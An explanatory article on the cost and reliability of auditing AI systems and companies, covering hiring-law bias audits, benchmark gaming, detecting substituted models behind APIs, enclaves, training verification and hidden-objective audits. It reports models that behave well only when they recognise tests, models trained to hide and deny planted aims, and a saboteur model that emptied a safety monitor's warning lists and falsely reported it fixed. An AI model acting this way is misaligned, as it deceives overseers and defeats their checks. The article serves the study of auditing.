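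The gap probably widens as systems do more on their own. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to make sure that test results are informative outside the settings tested. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' own use of AI in 2026 also suggests this, although his estimates are rough.

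An auditor can measure the gap by combining the benchmark's automatic results with a sample of human reviews. Suppose a model's fixes pass a benchmark's automatic tests 80% of the time, and the people who maintain the software would accept 50% of all the fixes, including none that fail the tests. If the maintainers review 100 random fixes, they can estimate their acceptance rate to within about 10 percentage points. Adding the automatic results from thousands of other fixes narrows that to about 8.5 points, so nearly all the information about the 30-point gap still comes from the 100 reviews.

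The reviews also apply only to the kind of software in the benchmark. If customers' projects are larger or less tidy, the auditor needs a sample of those too. A good benchmark score is most useful when the claim is modest, such as that a new version is no worse than the last at routine fixes, and when the maintainers have recently checked that the automatic tests' results match their own judgments.

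### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is an example of a law that relies on a narrow proxy. It covers software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates.

The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law doesn't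 set a minimum, and as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes, employers don't have to act on the result.

The ratio is easy to calculate, and a larger sample makes it more precise, but even an exact ratio leaves out a lot. With 100 applicants in each group, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, and with 10,000 in each, from about 0.78 to 0.83.

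For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and 15 of those are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.33. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, or show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

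Missing data can matter more than sampling error. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio would be between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the others.

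Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 reports, and 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. They may also use test data when there isn't enough real data, as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so that audit could not measure how the tool treats people.

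About half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that nearly all the ratios it collected were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to count the audit in the 53%.

*Null Compliance* mainly examined whether employers were publishing audits. In the law's first months, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study couldn't establish how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law, because the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover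 it, or might be ignoring the law. The study called this situation "null compliance". Employers have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, because publishing an audit can expose them to discrimination claims.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test complaints to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The number of complaints was therefore a poor proxy for violations, because a low number could mean that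 employers were obeying the law or that complaints were getting lost.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these bias audits. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including stronger reviews of published audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

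The department has since added a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases across all its work, with an initial budget of $4 million (WilmerHale, *Don't Try This In New York City*, 2026). The division could help find employers that should have published an audit, but an employer could still comply fully by publishing a ratio that reveals little about how it hires.

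Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting their figures to check even this narrow measure. The city doesn't keep a public collection of the audits. A central register in a standard format would have saved most of that time and would cost employers almost nothing.

### What happens when people aim for the proxy

A proxy usually works because the same causes affect both the proxy and the property. Good programmers, for example, tend to do well on programming tests. Once an AI developer tries to raise the test score, it will look for the easiest way, which may not improve the property. The old relationship between the two then no longer holds, so earlier measurements of the gap between them are out of date.

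A developer can inflate a model's score without altering any results. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, tests each on 400 questions and publishes the best score. On average, luck alone will raise that score to nearly 84%. An auditor who asks new questions will measure about 80%. But if the developer picks the version whose style most appeals to an AI judge, new questions won't reveal the problem if the same judge marks the answers. The auditor also needs experts or a different judge to mark them.

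Models that can learn many exceptions are especially hard to audit. If a bank approves every loan applicant whose income is above a fixed cutoff, an auditor can find the cutoff with about 20 well-chosen questions, each of which halves the remaining range, and will then know how the bank treats everyone. If the bank uses a large neural network instead, the auditor learns much less from those 20 questions, because the network could give the same answers as the cutoff rule and still treat all other applicants differently than the rule would.

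*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) states this idea as a theorem. It considers a company that may change its model after an audit as long as the new version still gives the answers the auditor saw. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, an auditor estimating a property such as equal treatment of two groups can do no better than choosing questions at random. In the paper's experiments on models that use tables of data, more flexible models were also harder to audit. The paper concludes that a company whose model can fit any data can always game an audit without losing much accuracy. An auditor therefore can't rule out such gaming from a limited set of answers, though the paper doesn't show that companies do it.

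Sometimes the system changes during a study even though no one intends to deceive the auditor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a system fails on 2% of real requests, but recognises 90% of test requests and always behaves well on those. Its measured failure rate will be 0.2%. An auditor who runs 299 tests to check that failures are rarer than 1% will pass this system about 55% of the time. If the system couldn't recognise any tests, it would pass about 0.2% of the time. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam as warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they behave when they think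 nobody is watching.

Secret questions disguised as ordinary traffic are harder for both the model and the developer to recognise as a test. Random selection stops the developer from guessing which cases the auditor will examine. But writing realistic new questions takes time, and developers often allow very little. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra and got four working days, according to NPR. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent evaluations often need at least 20 working days.

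Deeper access can reveal changes that black-box tests miss. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that avoids outright lies for fear of penalties but describes its methods vaguely. If the developer has edited the model's parameters by hand, black-box tests won't show it, but an auditor with the training code and data can find the edit. If it has trained many versions and kept the most flattering one, even retraining the model from the same code and data won't reveal the choice. The paper suggests that developers could register their plans in advance. An auditor could then compare the plan with the code and data, but would still have to make sure that the developer hadn't trained unreported versions.

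## What does it cost to check which model is running and how it was trained?

A company may claim that it has not trained an unreported version of its model, or that its customers get the version an auditor tested. These factual claims are narrower than "our assistant is safe", because they concern which weights a computer loaded and what calculations it ran. They are hard to check because the evidence is on the company's own machines. An auditor has to infer the facts from the model's answers, repeat some of the calculations, or rely on cryptography or special hardware.

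### Is the company serving the model it names?

Many businesses use a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers. The company running the API can save money by answering with a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways to do this. The provider can quantize the model (store its weights less precisely), send a random share of requests to a different model, or try to recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those.

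Served models also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely words, and some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

A single answer reveals little about which model produced it, because language models pick their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared batches of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token. If the API is running the same model, its answers should match the trusted copy's about as closely as answers within each batch match one another. To see how large a difference chance could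 produce, the auditor repeatedly mixes the two batches, splits them again at random, and recalculates the difference.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median detection rate for quantized and watermarked versions of a model was 77.4%, with false alarms held to 5%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights, when only one or two would be expected to by chance.

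*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. One of them sold versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 whose answers were statistically different from those of the official versions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

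A provider that uses a different model for only one answer in ten is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for this. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the claimed model, then works out where the API's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Sending each prompt to the API only once also makes the audit look more like ordinary traffic.

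Another problem is that honest providers run the same model differently. They choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition or add standing instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for these differences. The auditor runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable the answer's words are under that model. An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of the whole batch together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The auditor therefore corrects for the batch's shift, then counts the answers that are still over three standard deviations more improbable than expected. The provider fails if the count is higher than honest set-ups normally produce.

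One such audit takes 200 requests and two to eight minutes on a single GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. On 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The company also simulated providers that answered 10% of requests with another model. The audit caught these providers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

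The audit performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. With long answers and default settings, it never detected a 10% swap and detected a 25% swap only 7% of the time. When a different company served the same older release, the audit detected a 10% swap 69% of the time. The two earlier tests detected no substitutions in *API-TAIL*'s main comparison, but TokenRhythm adapted and calibrated those tests itself, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

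All of these tests need a trustworthy reference to compare the API with. The auditor can run a copy of a model whose weights are public, but for a closed model such as GPT or Claude, an outsider has only the official API or answers saved from an earlier test. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API with its own past answers, which could show that something has changed since an audit. But a new filter or standing instruction might have the same effect as a new model, so the auditor would still have to ask the developer what changed. The auditor also has to trust that the provider treats its requests like everyone else's.

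### Recomputing a sample of the answers

An auditor with the weights can check individual answers by repeating the calculation, but the same model often gives different results on the same prompt. Computers round numbers, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the machine is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a study that gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers.

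The DiFR method allows for this noise. Before producing each token, a model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. These random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed and has the weights can therefore work out which token the software should have picked.

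The verifier feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether each token is the one the copy would have chosen. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below the copy's choice. Rounding could easily have reversed scores of 10.01 and 10.02, but if the scores were 7 and 10, the provider probably didn't generate the token as claimed. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines that run the model as claimed.

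At a 1% false alarm rate, about 300 tokens were enough to detect a model quantized to 4 bits per weight almost every time. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Detection was hardest for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters when the honest machines included different types of GPU. In that case, the usual score didn't reliably detect a slight increase in randomness, although other ways of combining the shortfalls did better.

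A second version of DiFR needs as few as two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization, but the provider has to store and send compressed records of the model's internal calculations. To forge those records, a provider would have to run the real model, which would use up the money it hoped to save. But the records don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text and then run the real model over it.

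Recomputation is cheap because the auditor already has the answer and can process all its tokens at once, often three to five times faster than generating them. At a few dollars per million tokens, checking 10,000 tokens costs a few cents. If a provider uses a 4-bit model for 1% of its answers, the 3/p rule says an auditor needs to check about 300 random answers to have a 95% chance of including at least one from that model. At 300 tokens each, that is about 90,000 tokens, which costs well under a dollar. But if each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 300 honest answers will produce about three false alarms. The auditor then has to recheck those answers with a stricter limit, or choose longer answers.

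Getting access is the hardest part. DiFR requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. A developer could let a trusted body recompute answers on secure machines, but that body would also need an accurate record of what customers received and the random seeds used to generate it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend letting customers set the seed. For now, anyone can check an open model by switching off random word choice, which removes the need for a seed. However, a dishonest provider could serve the right model only for requests with that setting.

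*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the checker does very little of the computing. Two competing servers do the same calculation. If their results differ, the checker asks both for intermediate values to find where they first diverged. Each round halves the range to search, so finding the disputed step among a million takes about 20 rounds, and the checker has to work out only that step. This protects the customer as long as at least one server is honest, so the customer has to trust that the two aren't colluding.

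### Proving a test score without showing the model

Suppose a developer claims that its secret model scored 85% on a test. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The process has four steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. It reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later claim that it belonged to a different model.
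2. The auditor sends a question. The developer runs the model and returns the answer together with a proof.
3. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment. If the developer had used other weights or altered the answer, the proof would almost certainly fail.
4. They repeat this for each question, and the auditor marks the answers.

The auditor then knows how the committed weights performed on those questions. Unlike the formal proofs of behaviour that verifiers produce for small networks, this proof doesn't cover any other question. It also doesn't show that customers get the same weights, unless the developer also proves the answers it gives customers. Because the developer sees the questions to run them, the auditor can't safely reuse them.

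Generating the proofs takes a long time. These are published results for three systems:

| System | Model | Time to generate a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | about an hour |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
| ZKTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2,646 seconds per token |

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) still described zkLLM as the fastest existing system. If a model answers each question in a single pass, proving the 198 answers on GPQA Diamond at zkLLM's speed would take about 44 hours, and the 14,042 on MMLU about 130 days. Current models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof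 for every token. Proving one pass over the finished text might take much less time. DiFR's verifier runs such a pass, but without producing a proof. Even 15 minutes per answer would be far too slow for everyday use.

The model in the proof also differs from the one in the product. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues explain that existing proof systems require exact arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model's weights and calculations to whole-number approximations. The proof is therefore about a model that may occasionally answer differently from the real one. The auditor has to trust the cryptography, the proving software and the link between the committed model and the one on sale, but not the developer's computers.

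### Running the test inside a sealed computer

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a test in one when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal the questions:

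1. The enclave starts up from published software. The chip measures that software and signs the measurement with a secret key that its maker built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. If it matches the software they agreed on, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
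3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. It also produces an attestation that ties the score to fingerprints of the exact model, test program and questions, for anyone to see in a public log.
5. Later, a customer can send a question to an enclave that refuses to load any model whose fingerprint isn't in the log. The customer gets back a signed answer.

The last step shows that the product runs the model that was tested, which a test score alone can't show. It requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves as well.

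Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Their enclave couldn't use a GPU, so they had to quantize the model and run it on CPUs.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

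The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Nearly all of the slowdown came from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same processors without one.

Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected these to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times, while Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, cite a performance loss of less than 5%. Both figures are much better than the prototype's, but a large model needs many GPUs working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between the GPUs could leak secrets about the model.

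In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), using an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. None of the material was secret. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test program using made-up data, and Anthropic and the institute both read and approved it before the enclave ran it.

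The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. A longer test would need more computing time, but the approvals would probably take longer too if the parties had real secrets to protect.

Google ran a more realistic pilot in 2026, the one in which it could not see the evaluators' prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, while Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the weights. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their help, which suggests that a first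 audit of this kind takes a lot of skilled labour.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the pilot ran on Google's own cloud. The evaluators' secrets therefore depended on the enclave keeping Google out. Researchers have repeatedly broken earlier enclaves, for example by measuring tiny variations in timing. Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, since anyone with its signing keys could fake an attestation. Running the same test on two makers' chips makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely, because a flaw in either chip could expose the model and the questions.

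Companies may pay for much of this hardware for other reasons. Anthropic has described using similar technology to protect its weights from theft and to prove that it keeps users' data private. If a company already serves its models from enclaves, adding an attestation for auditors should cost much less than building the system just for them.

### How was the model trained?

People can often verify an ordinary program by rebuilding it from its source code and checking that the two copies have the same fingerprint. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no independent party can do this for a trained model. Repeating a large training run would cost millions of dollars, and rounding differences would probably produce different weights.

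An auditor can instead repeat parts of the training run. Choi and colleagues proposed methods for this in 2023, called proof of training data. The developer hands over its code, its training data in the order it was used, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The auditor picks some checkpoints at random, repeats the training from each one to the next, and checks whether the resulting weights nearly match the developer's. The auditor can also test whether the model has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on.

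The cost of checking a training run by repeating parts of it depends heavily on how many checkpoints the developer saved. Suppose a run took 10²⁵ operations on chips that each do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training. The run would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. If the checkpoints divide it into 100,000 segments and the developer faked 1% of them, an auditor who repeats 299 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of catching a fake. This takes about 21,000 chip-hours and costs about $42,000. With only 1,000 segments, the auditor would have to repeat about 26% of the run for the same chance, at a cost of about $3.6 million. But saving 100,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion parameters would take at least 20 petabytes of storage, which adds to the developer's costs.

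These checks are also less certain than the 95% figure implies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that they rely on rules of thumb, so someone may find an attack that defeats them, although it would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Rounding causes small differences in the weights that the auditor has to accept, and a developer might be able to hide something in them. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared data and code produced the model. Somebody still has to read the data to find out whether it contains, say, stolen medical records.

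### Looking for undeclared training runs

A developer that gives an honest account of one training run may have hidden another. To catch this, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that each one came from a run it had declared.

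Suppose a company has 100,000 chips of the kind described above and claims that it has made no undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations or more, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. In 90 days one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so a secret run of that size would occupy about 3,200 chips, or 3.2% of the total. If inspectors check the records of n random chips, their chance of finding at least one that took part is:

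1 − (1 − 0.032)ⁿ

Checking 93 chips gives a 95% chance of catching the company. The number is small because a large training run is hard to fit onto a few chips.

Spreading the run over a year would reduce it to about 800 chips at a time, but inspectors who check 93 chips every quarter would still have about a 95% chance of catching it by the end of the year. The company could also use all 100,000 chips and finish in about three days. Inspectors who looked only at what the chips were doing during a visit would probably miss that, which is why Shavit wanted the chips to keep records. With complete records, any one of the chips would reveal the run.

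The calculation assumes that the record from a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. If it does so only half the time, the inspectors need to sample 186 chips. They will also have to investigate innocent gaps in the records. If a company can't explain the records of 1% of its chips because of crashed experiments and poor bookkeeping, a sample of 93 will contain about one of them.

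Chips that the inspectors don't know about are a much more serious problem. If the company runs the secret job on 3,200 unregistered chips, checking all 100,000 registered ones won't reveal it. Inspectors therefore need a reliable list of who owns each chip, which means tracking chips from the factory through every sale. This may be the hardest part for rival states to trust.

In compute accounting, inspectors estimate how much work the chips did in total, for instance from physical measurements such as power use, and compare that with the work the company declared. In the same example, if 10% of the work were unaccounted for over 90 days, the missing amount would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for three secret runs. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for all but about 3% of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a company could cheat by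 exaggerating how many hardware operations its declared work needed. Recomputing a sample of that work makes this harder, because inspectors can then measure how many operations it really takes.

### Proofs and pilots for training

Cryptographic proofs of training are much further from practical use than proofs of single answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole run with existing methods would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. They propose proving only randomly chosen steps. Before training, the developer commits to its data, code and starting weights. During training, it publishes fingerprints of its intermediate results, while the auditor's device records fingerprints of the messages passing between machines. The auditor then picks a step, and the developer must prove that the declared procedure produces exactly those results.

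The auditor's device prevents the developer from publishing fingerprints for a run that never happened. To save storage, the developer in the example keeps only the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The auditor therefore has to issue most challenges during training.

Making a training run verifiable would add an estimated 2% to 10% to its cost, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that pays for making the machines round numbers the same way every time. This estimate is uncertain because it leaves out the cost of generating the proofs and relies partly on measurements from a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. One common way of dividing a large model among GPUs currently loses 64% to 89% of its communication speed when engineers make its results repeatable.

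The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Many leading models rely on at least one of these. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working demonstration would take about three years, compared with six to ten years for designing special verification chips.

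Engineers have begun to build parts of such systems. Amodo describes its own pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines DiFR with network recording devices on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification equipment on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a demonstration by the people who built the equipment. Amodo's article gives no error rates or costs for either project, so it is too early to say how well they work.

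### When a proof earns too much trust

*Don't Trust the Process* argues that this line of research can undermine accountability. To apply cryptography or statistics to a governance problem, researchers have to turn it into a computation, and the paper contends that they do so using shared assumptions that nobody has properly examined. It finds systematic fallacies in the results, which create loopholes that a dishonest company could exploit to gain more public trust than it deserves.

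An enclave can produce a correct attestation that still misleads people. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions that closely resemble a public safety test, runs the test in an enclave and publishes an attested score of 99%. The score is real, but the model may be no safer than before. Or suppose customers receive the model that the auditor tested, while the company's own staff use another one without safeguards. The attestation is correct, but a customer who sees the word "verified" may not think to ask about the other model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) also examines gaps in the assumptions behind cryptographic certificates for models.

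Defenders of these techniques can reply that both examples involve a conclusion that the proof never supported. Without the proof, the relying party would have the same doubts about the test and the other model, and would also have to ask whether the developer had made up the score. A proof removes one way of lying, which lets investigators spend their time on the others. Researchers in the field often acknowledge these limits themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a chip used to search for security flaws can't detect whether its user means to repair them or exploit them. It recommends combining hardware checks with on-site inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Don't Trust the Process* itself calls for better technical and non-technical verification, so the two sides disagree less than its title suggests.

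The reply works well for a customer who wants to know which model it is paying for, because the proven claim is almost the same as the one the customer cares about. It is weaker when developers choose what to prove. A company that can cheaply prove its model's identity, but not its safety, has a strong incentive to publicise the proof of identity and hope that people infer safety. Regulators and customers could prevent some of this by deciding which claims a company has to prove. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, so that decision is still open.

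## What does it take to check a model's aims or a company's safety practices?

An auditor who has confirmed which weights a company is running still doesn't know what the model might try to do, or whether the company follows its safety policy. "Our model has no harmful hidden aim" covers every situation the model could encounter, and "we follow our safety policy" covers all of the company's daily work. No single test can settle claims this broad. Auditors can search for signs of a hidden aim, and they can break a claim about practices into smaller claims and check those.

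### Searching for a hidden aim

Random testing is a poor way to find a hidden aim, because the model may act on that aim only in particular circumstances. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) describes a model trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to treat everyone else normally. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic could send it thousands of requests without seeing this bias.

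Researchers can measure how well auditors search by planting an aim in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (the automatic graders developers use in training) by exploiting the graders' known quirks, even when users wouldn't want that. They also trained it not to admit this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query it. Four teams are too few to show how much the extra access helped, since the teams may also have differed in skill.

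A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an agent play the same game, and it succeeded in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to success. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers also used this game while developing the agent.

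AuditBench extends the game to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and listed ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many fragments of plain text, which the model under investigation continued outside the usual chat format. The model was more likely to reveal there what it hid as an assistant.

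White-box tools helped less in AuditBench. When one tool changed the model's internal calculations to make it more honest, the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. This is consistent with the earlier result that the team without deeper access failed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which AuditBench's agent couldn't. A more capable agent might also have used the white-box tools better.

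How researchers had trained a model mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and on these no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a real model with a hidden aim would resemble.

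Anthropic has also tested the process it uses to audit its own models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by tossing a coin for each model. In one conversation, the agent asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

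The automated agent's overall results flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always scored individual conversations correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. If 10 out of 2,000 conversations show clear sabotage and score 10 for misbehaviour instead of the usual 3, the average rises by only 0.035. The human auditor caught the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. But the auditor knew to look for sabotage, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it from an audit.

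### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

An auditor who sees a model disable a safety monitor has strong evidence of a problem. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the auditor may have missed something. That result is more reassuring if the search usually finds problems when they exist.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim, and that the auditor never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds such aims 58% of the time, as AuditBench's best tool did with its planted behaviours, finding nothing lowers the chance to:

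0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

If the search succeeds 22% of the time, as it did with the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8%. To lower it to 1%, the search would have to succeed about 91% of the time.

These success rates come from planted behaviours, and the rate for real models is unknown. An aim that developed gradually in training might be harder to find than one researchers added in a short burst at the end. A real model might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms either, because its agent has to list ten guesses about every model and can't report that a model is harmless.

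Trying a different method can help more than repeating the same one. AuditBench includes a model with a hidden bias against laws regulating AI. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with some of the other tools. An auditor who finds nothing with several unrelated methods therefore has better evidence that nothing is hidden than one who runs the same search many times.

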